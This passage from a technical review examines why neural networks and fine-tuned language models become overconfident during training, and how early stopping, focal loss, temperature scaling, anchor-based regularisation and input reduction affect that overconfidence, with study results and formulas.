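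They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations, using four sets of mathematics and trivia questions and models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy.

Base models were no longer well calibrated on mathematics questions when they reasoned step by step before answering. This fits the theory, because a model can rarely predict the answer before it has done the reasoning. The models were underconfident. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right but often made up a much smaller share of their responses than that accuracy would justify.

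As a more direct test, the researchers trained adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed) to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of answer, the models were better calibrated where the adapter's predictions were more accurate.

These evaluations used only finished models, so they do not show how semantic calibration develops during pretraining. The smaller models were less accurate, as early checkpoints are, but no worse calibrated. Pythia's next-token results have the same pattern.

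The theory gives much less assurance in fine-tuning, where several passes over a small dataset make the training loss a poor guide to the loss on new data. Reinforcement-learning post-training does not maximize likelihood, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it often caused overconfidence, while Zhu and colleagues found that it did little further harm to the calibration of a model already fine-tuned on instructions.

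### Fine-tuned classifiers

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pretrained to fill in missing words, after fine-tuning them on three language tasks. Both were calibrated when tested on data from the same source as the fine-tuning data. On data from other sources, they were much better calibrated than older models without pretraining.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, measured calibration throughout fine-tuning and reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained RoBERTa and another pretrained model, T5, to classify sentiment, news, question topics and the logical relation between two sentences. Early on, accuracy and confidence rose at different speeds, and the ECE went up or down depending on which was rising faster. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence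 and the ECE kept rising.

In their comparison of calibration methods, a T5 model with ordinary fine-tuning classified 86.5% of sentence pairs correctly with an average confidence of 94.9%. Its ECE was 8.35 percentage points, which is exactly the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy before rounding, so underconfident bins contributed essentially nothing. On a harder collection of sentence pairs, its accuracy fell to 31.3%, while its average confidence fell only to 85.6%.

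Chen, Yuan and colleagues also emphasise that the models became steadily more confident in their wrong predictions. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems, because it can also happen in perfectly calibrated models. Suppose one checkpoint gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6, a later one gives every prediction 0.9, and both are perfectly calibrated. Average confidence in wrong predictions rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while the share of predictions that are wrong falls from 40% to 10%. The rise in ECE after accuracy levelled off is stronger evidence, because improving accuracy cannot explain it.

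Their account of the two stages helps reconcile conflicting results about model size. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were better calibrated, especially on the Wikipedia entities, where they were also more accurate. Chen, Yuan and colleagues found that larger versions of T5 and RoBERTa had a higher ECE on question topics, where accuracy had stopped improving with size. In both studies, calibration depended on whether accuracy could still rise along with confidence.

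He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared the calibration of a single model after pretraining and after fine-tuning. They first tested how well pretrained RoBERTa was calibrated when filling in masked words in seven text collections. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 2.7% and 7.5% with 15% of the words masked, as in pretraining, and between 4.3% and 10.1% with half of them masked. The model therefore stayed fairly well calibrated even with much less context.

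They then fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether two questions from Quora have the same meaning, and measured its confidence during training on new Quora questions, pairs of tweets, and Wikipedia passages, to which the task does not apply. Confidence rose on all three. It was highest on the Wikipedia passages throughout training and came close to 100% after three epochs. These passages have no correct label, so an ECE cannot measure this high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

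He and colleagues conclude that early stopping cannot fix this problem. Confidence on the Wikipedia passages rose during training, so an earlier checkpoint would have been somewhat less confident on them. But every checkpoint they measured was at least as confident on those passages as on real pairs of questions, so stopping sooner would not have made low confidence a useful sign of an irrelevant input.

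### Fine-tuned models that write text

After their pretraining tests, Zhu and colleagues studied instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. They trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model for three epochs on each of two datasets: Alpaca, which another language model generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. In almost every setting, more training made calibration worse, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Alpaca worsened calibration more than an OpenAssistant sample of the same size, which the researchers attributed to Alpaca's many similar examples.

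On MMLU, the first epoch of fine-tuning on OpenAssistant improved the model's calibration, perhaps because the model had learned to follow the test's instructions, but the ECE rose quickly in later epochs. When the researchers trained only a small adapter (LoRA), further epochs typically raised the ECE by only about 0.001. One would expect this if the damage comes from fitting the small dataset closely. However, they measured calibration on web text, Wikipedia and exam questions, not on new instructions, so some of the damage may come from the model drifting away from its pretraining.

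*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers more models and tasks. The researchers fine-tuned six models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on translation, question answering and mathematics. They compared how well 12 confidence scores, such as the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, worked before and after fine-tuning. Across the 216 combinations of model, task and score, the score worked worse after fine-tuning in 112 and better in 104.

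The paper calls this calibration, but its measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, differs from ECE. It measures how good the remaining answers are as one discards the least confident ones. A ratio of 1 means that discarding by confidence removes the worst answers first, and 0 means it does no better than discarding at random. The ratio depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it would not change if fine-tuning raised every answer's confidence score by the same amount, however overconfident the model became.

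The nearly even split may also be partly an artefact. In all 18 pairings of model and task, average token probability and average token entropy changed by nearly equal and opposite amounts. For example, the ratio for BART on translation changed by +0.209 for probability and −0.208 for entropy. High entropy means low confidence, so this pattern would appear if the calculation treated high entropy as high confidence. A fall in the ratio for entropy would then be an improvement. For average token probability alone, where the direction is clear, the ratio rose in 13 of the 18 pairings.

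Over ten epochs of fine-tuning, the researchers found that the average log-probabilities of the answers tended to rise. From one epoch to the next, between 51% and 68% of answers gained confidence, depending on the model and task. Most of these answers did not improve in quality, though this includes answers whose quality stayed the same. In mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, quality usually stays the same between two epochs. The rise in log-probabilities is consistent with growing overconfidence, but establishing that would require comparing confidence with accuracy.

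### More epochs, fewer problems solved

Overconfidence has a practical cost when someone samples many answers and can check them, as with computer code or formal proofs. The usual measure is pass@N, the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. They used the ordinary cross-entropy loss and trained the model to give only the final answer. On 500 test problems, more training helped with one attempt and hurt with many:

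| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

If a model gives the correct answer to problem i with probability $p_i$, then over n problems

$$\text{pass@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^N\right]$$

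For a single problem, a higher chance of success $p_i$ always raises pass@N. Across several problems, pass@N also depends on how evenly those chances are spread. A model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other has a pass@1 of 50%, and more attempts do not help. A model with a 10% chance on each has a pass@1 of 10% but a pass@16 of 81%. If the Llama model had been equally likely to solve every test problem, its pass@16 would have risen from 51% to 71% between the first and fourth epochs. It actually fell from 30.0% to 22.9%, so the model's chances of success had become much more uneven across problems.

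Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. For each test problem, they measured the probability of the answer that the model produces when it always picks the most likely token. This probability rose markedly over the four epochs, and by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct. An overconfident model tends to repeat the same wrong answer across samples. When they trained the model on worked solutions instead, its confidence rose only slightly and coverage fell much less, with pass@64 going from 61.7% after three epochs to 60.9% after five.

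The argument needs those confidence measurements because a fall in pass@N is not enough to show overconfidence. Suppose a problem has two candidate answers, with an 80% and a 20% chance of being right. With one attempt, the best strategy is to always give the first answer. With two attempts, it is best to sample the first answer with probability 0.8, as a calibrated model does. With 16 attempts, the best probability is about 0.52. A calibrated model is therefore too confident to maximize pass@N when N is large, and pass@N could fall because a model had moved from underconfidence to calibration.

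The researchers regard the fall as a new kind of overfitting, which arises because cross-entropy trains the model for a single attempt. But cross-entropy already penalises the uneven model heavily. That model never solves the second problem, so its loss is infinite, while the model with a 10% chance on each problem has a loss of 2.30. Ordinary loss overfitting may therefore explain much of the fall, and choosing the checkpoint by NLL on held-out problems might have avoided some of it.

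They also tried to limit confidence directly by training on the negative logarithm of $1-(1-p)^N$, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. This multiplies the usual gradient on each example by

$$F = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For N = 256, F is about 0.2 when the correct answer has a probability of 0.01 and almost zero when it has a probability of 0.1. Training stops raising an answer's probability once the model is likely to find it within N samples. When the model was trained on worked solutions with an approximate version of the loss and N = 64, pass@64 after five epochs was 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for cross-entropy. However, pass@1 fell from 9.9% to 7.8%. The result supports the overconfidence explanation, although the new loss also makes training focus on harder problems.

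### Trouble before the first epoch ends

Fine-tuning can harm a model before it has seen any example twice. Chen, Raventós and colleagues paused training during the first epoch and calculated how a further step on unseen training problems would affect the loss based on pass@256. After 11% of the epoch, a step on problems of any difficulty would have lowered this loss. After 86%, a step on the second-easiest group would no longer have lowered it, and a step on the easiest group would have raised it. Exact repetition cannot be the cause, since the model had not seen these problems. They may have been so similar to earlier ones that training on them mainly raised the model's confidence.

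*TrialJev* (Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen models to judge whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. The runs were planned for three epochs, with checkpoints saved along the way. Across ten runs with models of 9 or 27 billion parameters, the loss on held-out patients was lowest at step 400 (about 0.7 epochs) in seven runs, at step 200 in two, and after the first epoch in only one. In the seven runs where it was lowest at step 400, the loss then rose while accuracy stayed similar.

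For two runs whose loss was lowest at step 200, the researchers also tested the step-400 checkpoint on new patients. In one run, accuracy barely changed, from 75.2% to 75.5%, but the ECE rose from 0.026 to 0.079. In the other, the ECE rose less, from 0.028 to 0.039.

The number of epochs understates how often the model saw each patient's notes. The training set has 9,302 patient-trial pairs but only 60 patients, so by step 400 the model had seen each patient's notes about 107 times on average, with different trials. It could have started to fit the details of those 60 patients long before it repeated a pair. The exact timing is uncertain because Ibrahim and colleagues had only 15 held-out patients for choosing checkpoints, and in one run the loss on them swung between 0.54 and 1.04 from one checkpoint to another.

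## What stopping early or changing the loss achieves

If overconfidence comes from logits that grow late in training, stopping early should reduce it, and so should a loss that rewards high confidence less. Researchers have tried both, mostly to get better probabilities, and their results are also evidence on whether the explanation is right.

### Stopping at the best epoch

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs with cross-entropy, and another with a version of focal loss. Afterwards they looked back for the epochs with the lowest ECE, NLL and error on validation images, and measured those checkpoints on the test set:

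| Checkpoint chosen by | Cross-entropy: epoch | Error | ECE | Focal loss: epoch | Error | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% | 257 | 5.52% | 0.85% |
| Lowest validation NLL | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% | 266 | 5.34% | 1.33% |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% | 343 | 4.99% | 1.43% |
| None (full training) | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% | 350 | 4.98% | 1.55% |

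With cross-entropy, the checkpoint from epoch 151 had well under half the ECE of the final one, as the overfitting account predicts. Its ECE was lower even though it made more mistakes and so had more room for overconfidence. The earlier checkpoint's ECE was 23% of its error rate, compared with 88% for the final checkpoint.

The checkpoint from epoch 151 made 239 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images than the final network. In the logistic regression studied by Wu and colleagues, a well-chosen stopping time brings the loss close to the lowest possible value, but this ResNet was still learning to classify images while its confidence grew. Temperature scaling avoids the extra mistakes. Dividing the final network's logits by 2.5 lowered its ECE to 1.35% and left its error at 4.95%, both better than the checkpoint's.

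The choice of epoch 151 also depends on the training schedule. The learning rate fell tenfold after epoch 150, and a cut like this usually brings a sudden gain in accuracy. The best checkpoint for calibration therefore came just after that gain. With a different schedule, it might have come much earlier or later.

### How focal loss limits confidence

The focal-loss network mostly avoided this trade-off. Its final checkpoint was about as accurate as the cross-entropy network's and had roughly a third of the ECE. Stopping it at its best epoch for calibration raised its classification error by only about half a percentage point.

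Mukhoti and colleagues worked out how the focal-loss multiplier, $(1-p)^\gamma$, changes the gradient on the last layer's weights. If p is the correct label's probability, the new gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times

$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

For γ = 3, this factor is 1.29 at p = 0.1, about 1 at p = 0.25, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. An example that the network gets badly wrong therefore has a slightly larger effect than under cross-entropy, while one that it gets right with a confidence of 0.9 has almost none. This explains why the focal-loss networks in their experiment had larger last-layer weights than the cross-entropy networks early in training and smaller ones by the end.

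The focal-loss networks were less confident even in the early epochs because the features entering their last layer were smaller. Mukhoti and colleagues found that these features were largest in the cross-entropy network throughout training, and smaller at higher values of γ.

Focal loss slows the growth of confidence but doesn't limit it, because with a one-hot target the loss is still lowest at a probability of 1. In the earlier example with a single weight and a single training example, the logit gap eventually grows as a quarter of log t when γ = 3. At t ≈ 6,640, the gap is about 2.8 and the confidence is 0.94 with focal loss, compared with 8.8 and 0.9998 with cross-entropy.

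Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge, which makes its good calibration harder to interpret. Suppose that a label is correct with probability 0.9 and the model cannot tell the examples apart. Average cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 0.9, but average focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 0.65. Focal loss therefore causes underconfidence on data that a network cannot memorise. Where it can memorise the data, this bias counteracts the overconfidence from fitting one-hot labels, and a suitable γ may make the two roughly cancel.

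The bias appears in one of their own experiments, on sentiment classification, where focal loss with γ = 3 raised the ECE from 7.37% to 16.05%. The best temperature for this model was 0.5, and a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the model was underconfident.

Very large values of γ stall training while the predictions are still ambiguous, because from about γ = 7 the gradient almost vanishes once the correct label has a probability of 0.5. Mukhoti and colleagues chose γ = 5 for examples whose correct label has a probability below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest, which is the version in the table above. On CIFAR-100, this version lowered the 50-layer ResNet's ECE from 17.52% to 4.5% and barely changed its error.

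### Stopping on refinement

The trade-off in the cross-entropy results arises because one checkpoint has to provide both the best probabilities and the best ability to tell classes apart. *Rethinking Early Stopping* proposes choosing the checkpoint for the second of these and correcting the probabilities afterwards. The method builds on the division of the expected loss into calibration and refinement. For a classifier f, the paper proves that

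$$\text{refinement} = \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration} = \mathrm{Risk}(f) - \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f)$$

Risk is the expected loss, and g can be any function that corrects the classifier's output probabilities.

Searching over every recalibration function g would badly overfit a finite validation set, so the researchers search only over temperatures. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation set and record the loss before and after scaling. The loss after scaling estimates the refinement error, and the amount by which scaling lowers the loss estimates the calibration error.

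Suppose that an early checkpoint has a refinement loss of 0.20 and a calibration loss of 0.02, and a later one has 0.17 and 0.08. Ordinary early stopping selects the first checkpoint because its total loss is lower, at 0.22 against 0.25. If temperature scaling then removes the calibration loss from both, the second checkpoint is better, at 0.17 against 0.20.

The researchers trained two kinds of network on three image collections, ten times each. (SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.) The table compares the average test NLL for the two ways of choosing an epoch, with temperature scaling applied in both cases:

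| Network | Images | Lowest validation NLL | Lowest validation NLL after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet | SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gains are about 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR datasets and close to zero on SVHN. They are small because temperature scaling has already corrected most of the overconfidence in both columns. The remaining gain comes from training somewhat longer. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. On CIFAR-100, the NLL fell but accuracy did not improve.

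The researchers also trained small neural networks and boosted decision trees on 196 tabular datasets. On the 65 larger datasets, NLL reached its best value at an earlier epoch, on average, than any other measure they tried. NLL after temperature scaling reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked later still. Loss overfitting therefore usually begins while a model is still improving in other ways, and it occurs in other kinds of model besides image networks. Choosing the epoch by scaled loss helped on most of the larger datasets, but the results were noisy on datasets with fewer than about 10,000 examples.

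### Why the two minima differ

The paper explains the separation with a linear classifier for two equally common classes. Inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and the true weights are $w^*$. Two numbers describe any fitted weight vector w:

$$\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}, \qquad a_w = \frac{w^\top \Sigma w^*}{\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma}$$

The researchers call $\lVert w\rVert_\Sigma$ the model's confidence level and $a_w$ its expertise level. Scaling up the weight vector raises confidence but leaves expertise unchanged. The error rate and the refinement loss depend only on expertise. The model is perfectly calibrated when its confidence and expertise levels are equal.

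A model with an expertise level of 2 has an error rate of about 16%. If its confidence level is 4, it is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 calibrates it exactly. Training does not guarantee that the two levels match. In the linear classifiers that Soudry and colleagues studied, the weight vector's direction changes slowly late in training, which can raise expertise, while its length keeps growing.

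The model also shows that calibration can reach its best point after refinement does. The researchers varied the penalty on large weights in logistic regression, treating a weaker penalty as equivalent to longer training. When most features were about equally informative, calibration was usually best at a stronger penalty than refinement was, which matches the usual pattern in image classifiers, where calibration peaks early. When only a few features were informative, the order reversed. On such data, a checkpoint saved before classification is at its best could be less well calibrated than a later one.

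### If calibration follows training anyway

Temperature scaling makes the overconfidence of the unscaled network less important. In 2021, Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, went further and argued that preventing overconfidence during training can make the final probabilities worse. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and with three methods that restrain confidence:

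| Training method | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 19.53% | 1.35% | 64.6% |
| Label smoothing | 2.27% | 1.37% | 63.7% |
| Penalty on the size of the logits | 8.07% | 3.92% | 63.1% |
| Focal loss | 2.34% | 2.14% | 60.4% |

Cross-entropy gave the worst calibration before scaling and the best after it, and the same was true on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On a collection of newsgroup posts, however, the penalty on the logits gave a lower ECE after scaling than cross-entropy did.

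They argue that the restraints erase differences between easy and hard examples. For each training image, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. In the cross-entropy network, the largest logits covered a wide range and differed between images learned early and late. The other methods pushed the logits closer together, most clearly with label smoothing and the logit penalty. A single temperature rescales all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot restore the lost differences.

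They also tried the opposite of focal loss, multiplying the usual loss by $(1+p)^\gamma$ to give confident examples more weight. In most cases this made the networks more overconfident before temperature scaling, but after scaling, their ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was lower than with cross-entropy. None of these losses was best on every dataset. Ordinary cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and mild focal loss was best on the newsgroup posts.

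Mukhoti and colleagues' results conflict with this. After temperature scaling, focal loss with the varying γ had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all 11 of their combinations of network and dataset, by 0.02 to 3.72 percentage points. It also had a lower ECE before scaling on all but the sentiment task.

Part of the conflict probably comes from how Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each restraint. They took the value that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before scaling. For focal loss on CIFAR-100 this was γ = 5, which lowered accuracy by more than four points. Someone who planned to scale the outputs afterwards would have less reason to choose such a strong restraint. Mukhoti and colleagues' version of focal loss lost almost no accuracy on the same images.

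The practical part of the objection holds despite the disagreement, because in both studies temperature scaling removed most of the overconfidence of a fully trained cross-entropy network without reducing accuracy. This also fits the account of growing logits, since a single temperature could not correct the error if the error varied greatly from image to image. But temperature scaling needs labelled data from the source on which people will use the model. Wang and colleagues left changes of source to future work, noting that such changes might matter most in practice.

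### Easy and hard examples

Temperature scaling would make late overconfidence harmless if late training kept the predictions in order, with more confident ones more likely to be right. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) found in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* that late training preserves this order for some images and damages it for others.

They tested the confidence ranking by discarding predictions, least confident first, and tracking the error rate among the rest. On CIFAR-100, their network was wrong on about 29% of all images but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about. They averaged this error rate over every possible cut-off to score the ranking, then subtracted the score of an ideal ranking, which would put every wrong prediction below every right one. Like the prediction-rejection ratio used for fine-tuned language models, the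 resulting score depends only on the order of the predictions.

Geifman and colleagues took a convolutional network trained for 250 epochs and split 10,000 held-out images into two halves by the final network's confidence. In the less confident half, the ranking improved until the end of training. In the more confident half, it was best at around epoch 130 and then deteriorated, until the final network was among the worst of all the checkpoints.

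They think a network learns easy images early. By epoch 80, its confidence on the easiest ones had levelled off. Later updates mainly fit the hard images, whose loss is still large, and disturb the estimates for the easy ones as a side effect.

The grouping may exaggerate the decline. Any wrong prediction in the more confident half is necessarily one on which the final network was too confident, which puts that network at a disadvantage against earlier checkpoints. But the same selection applies to the less confident half, where the final network ranked best.

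On this evidence, no single checkpoint gives the best confidence for every image. Geifman and colleagues therefore kept the final network's labels and took the confidence from earlier checkpoints. Their first method sorts images into groups by difficulty and uses labelled data to find the best checkpoint for each group. It reduced the excess ranking error by 18% on CIFAR-100 and by 2% on ImageNet.

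A simpler method, which needs no extra labels, averages the confidence in the final label over checkpoints spread from 40% of the way through training to the end. With 50 checkpoints, it reduced the excess ranking error by 22% on CIFAR-100, 12% on SVHN and 6% on CIFAR-10.

The averaged scores were still better after calibration. When Geifman and colleagues applied Platt scaling to both sets of scores, the NLL on CIFAR-100 was 0.430 with averaging and 0.539 without it. Some of this gain may come from averaging itself, which tends to cancel errors even when the models are equally good. But averaging over checkpoints also improved the ranking produced by an ensemble of separately trained networks, by about 12% on CIFAR-100.

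Mukhoti and colleagues' results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 also suggest that cross-entropy training does damage on easy images. After temperature scaling, the cross-entropy network gave 11.5% of test images a confidence above 99%, and it was right on 97.4% of them. The focal-loss network gave 31.1% of images such high confidence and was right on 99.7% of them. The difference was much smaller between the 50-layer networks, which were both right on more than 99.7% of their high-confidence images.

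Tao, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Calibrating a Deep Neural Network with Its Predecessors* that early stopping fails to calibrate networks, even though miscalibration is linked to overfitting. They analyse the overfitting of each block of layers separately. Their method searches for a good combination of blocks with weights from different earlier stages of training, whereas ordinary early stopping takes every block from the same epoch.

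### An early checkpoint as a guide

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a way to keep the early checkpoint's uncertainty without its lower accuracy. They first examined training runs of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 and the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. In all three, validation ECE was lowest early and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little.

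Between an early and a later step of fine-tuning on SciQ, another set of science questions, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% and its ECE rose from 2.82% to 6.33%. A Qwen3 model gained more accuracy, from 95.3% to 96.7%, and its ECE rose less, from 2.37% to 3.14%.

The EUA-Cal method first trains a model with cross-entropy up to an epoch chosen on validation data and freezes a copy, called the anchor. Training then runs for the full schedule with two terms added to the loss. The first, weighted by α, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the anchor's predictions to the current model's. The second, weighted by β, compares the current model's predictions with another set of probabilities computed from the anchor's features.

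The method obtains this second set by averaging the anchor's features over the training examples of each class, giving more weight to examples where the anchor assigned the correct label a high probability. It then measures how similar an example's features are to each class average and turns the similarities into probabilities with softmax. An example between two classes gets a spread-out distribution.

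Both added terms have the same form as cross-entropy with softened targets. The gradient on an example's logits is therefore zero when the prediction for each label k equals

$$p_k = \frac{\tau_k + \alpha\, p_k^{\text{anchor}} + \beta\, q_k}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

where $\tau_k$ is the one-hot target and $q_k$ the probability from the features. Take α = β = 0.2, within the recommended range of 0.1 to 0.3. If the anchor and the features both give the correct label a probability of 0.6, the target is 0.89. If both give it 0.99, the target is 0.997. Training no longer rewards unlimited growth of the logits, and uncertain examples have lower targets than clear ones.

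Label smoothing, which softens every target equally, gave the ResNet an ECE of 3.74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.36% for ordinary training and 0.54% for EUA-Cal.

To test whether the anchor has to come from early in training, Xie and colleagues repeated the experiments with a later checkpoint that had higher validation accuracy but also a higher ECE. The table shows test ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

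| Model and data | Ordinary training | Late anchor | Early anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.36% (94.6%) | 2.14% (94.8%) | 0.54% (94.6%) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.19% (76.8%) | 6.24% (78.1%) | 1.28% (77.7%) |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54% (64.5%) | 3.63% (66.2%) | 1.38% (65.3%) |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 17.24% (81.3%) | 9.71% (80.1%) | 3.60% (80.9%) |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 6.54% (92.8%) | 6.64% (92.9%) | 1.67% (92.7%) |
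| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 6.42% (93.4%) | 5.11% (94.3%) | 2.19% (93.9%) |

The early anchor gave the lowest ECE in every row, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training. This is stronger evidence for the overfitting account than a comparison of two checkpoints, because the models in the last two columns trained with the same added terms and reached similar accuracy. A late checkpoint has nearly fitted the training labels, so its predictions on the training examples are close to one-hot and soften the targets very little, while an early checkpoint still makes less confident predictions on many of those examples.

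The late anchor also reduced ECE in five of the six rows, so some of the benefit comes from using softer targets, whatever their source.

For the ResNet on the two CIFAR collections, the best anchor came from epoch 60, when the learning rate first fell. An anchor from epoch 40 gave lower accuracy, and later ones gave a much higher ECE. For Llama3-8B on both ARC sets, the best anchor was instead the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning. Here the method keeps the fine-tuned model close to one that was already fairly well calibrated, so the ARC results are weak evidence of when overfitting begins during fine-tuning.

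Xie and colleagues compared EUA-Cal with other training methods but not with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 to 1.35% in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment and 0.95% in Wang and colleagues'. The networks and numbers of bins differed, but EUA-Cal's advantage over an ordinary network is probably much smaller when that network has a fitted temperature.

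### Inputs from another source

A fitted temperature may not suit data from a new source, so a remedy applied during training could be more useful in that case. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and tested it on other question sets. EUA-Cal lowered the ECE from 18.25% to 9.25% on ARC-Challenge and from 25.42% to 12.48% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. The two lower figures are still several times the 1.67% that it reached on new questions from ARC-Easy.

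Unlike these questions, images from classes outside the training set have no correct answer that the model could give, so researchers test whether a network is less confident on them than on familiar images. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar images. A 110-layer ResNet scored 61.7% with cross-entropy and 96.7% with focal loss at γ = 3. Temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy network's score slightly, to 59.7%. But a wider ResNet scored 96.8% with cross-entropy, which left little room for improvement. The first network's large gain may therefore reflect a weakness of that network as much as a general benefit of focal loss.

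EUA-Cal made little difference on this test. It raised the AUROC by an average of 1.3 percentage points across four pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, it rose from 87.4% to 89.2%, although the ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by 84%.

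## Input reduction and its test on earlier checkpoints

House numbers are unfamiliar to a network trained on CIFAR-10 because they come from a different dataset. Input reduction instead creates unfamiliar inputs by deleting most of the words from an ordinary question or sentence. Feng and colleagues intended it to explain predictions, reasoning that the words left after removing the unimportant ones should be those the model relies on. The remaining words were usually meaningless to people, yet the models gave the same answers and kept most of their confidence.

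### The algorithm

Let S be a sentence of n words and y the label that the model predicts for it. Write $f(S)[y]$ for the probability the model gives to y, and $S_{-i}$ for the sentence without its i-th word. The importance of that word is the fall in probability when it is missing:

$$g(w_i \mid S) = f(S)[y] - f(S_{-i})[y]$$

If the model gives y a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence and 0.91 without the word "the", the importance of "the" is −0.01. The least important word is the one whose deletion leaves y with the highest probability.

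Computing this exactly takes one run of the model for every word. Feng and colleagues used a shortcut that needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole sentence. The model represents each word by a vector $e_i$, called its embedding, and the shortcut scores the word by

$$e_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log f(S)[y]}{\partial e_i}$$

This approximates how far $\log f(S)[y]$ would fall if the embedding were set to zero. Such approximations are reliable only for small changes, and deleting a word is not one. An error cannot produce a spurious reduced input, because the algorithm also checks the model's actual prediction. At worst, the algorithm chooses a poor word to delete and may stop sooner than necessary.

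The algorithm deletes the least important word, rescores the remaining words, and repeats this until another deletion would change the predicted label. The words left are the reduced input.

Scoring the words again at each step greatly changes which words remain. The question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" shrank to a few words such as "What won due to". Each deleted word was the least important at the time, but the ranking shifted drastically from step to step. A word that ranked high in the full question can therefore be deleted a few steps later, so the remaining words often differ from those that an ordinary importance ranking would highlight.

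Deleting one word at a time can also lead to a dead end, where every further deletion changes the label even though a different order would have gone further. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions and tries deleting any of the least important words from each. For a current length of L words and a maximum beam size of k, the beam size is

$$\max(1, \min(k, L-3))$$

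With k = 5, for example, the search considers five deletions when eight or more words remain, three when six remain, and one when four or fewer remain. Considering fewer deletions is meant to protect important words in short inputs.

### The Broncos question

One of the paragraphs used to test reading comprehension describes where two American football teams prepared for the Super Bowl. The Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model has to mark the answer in the paragraph, so it gives one probability for the answer's first word and another for its last:

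| Question | Confidence in first word | Confidence in last word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |

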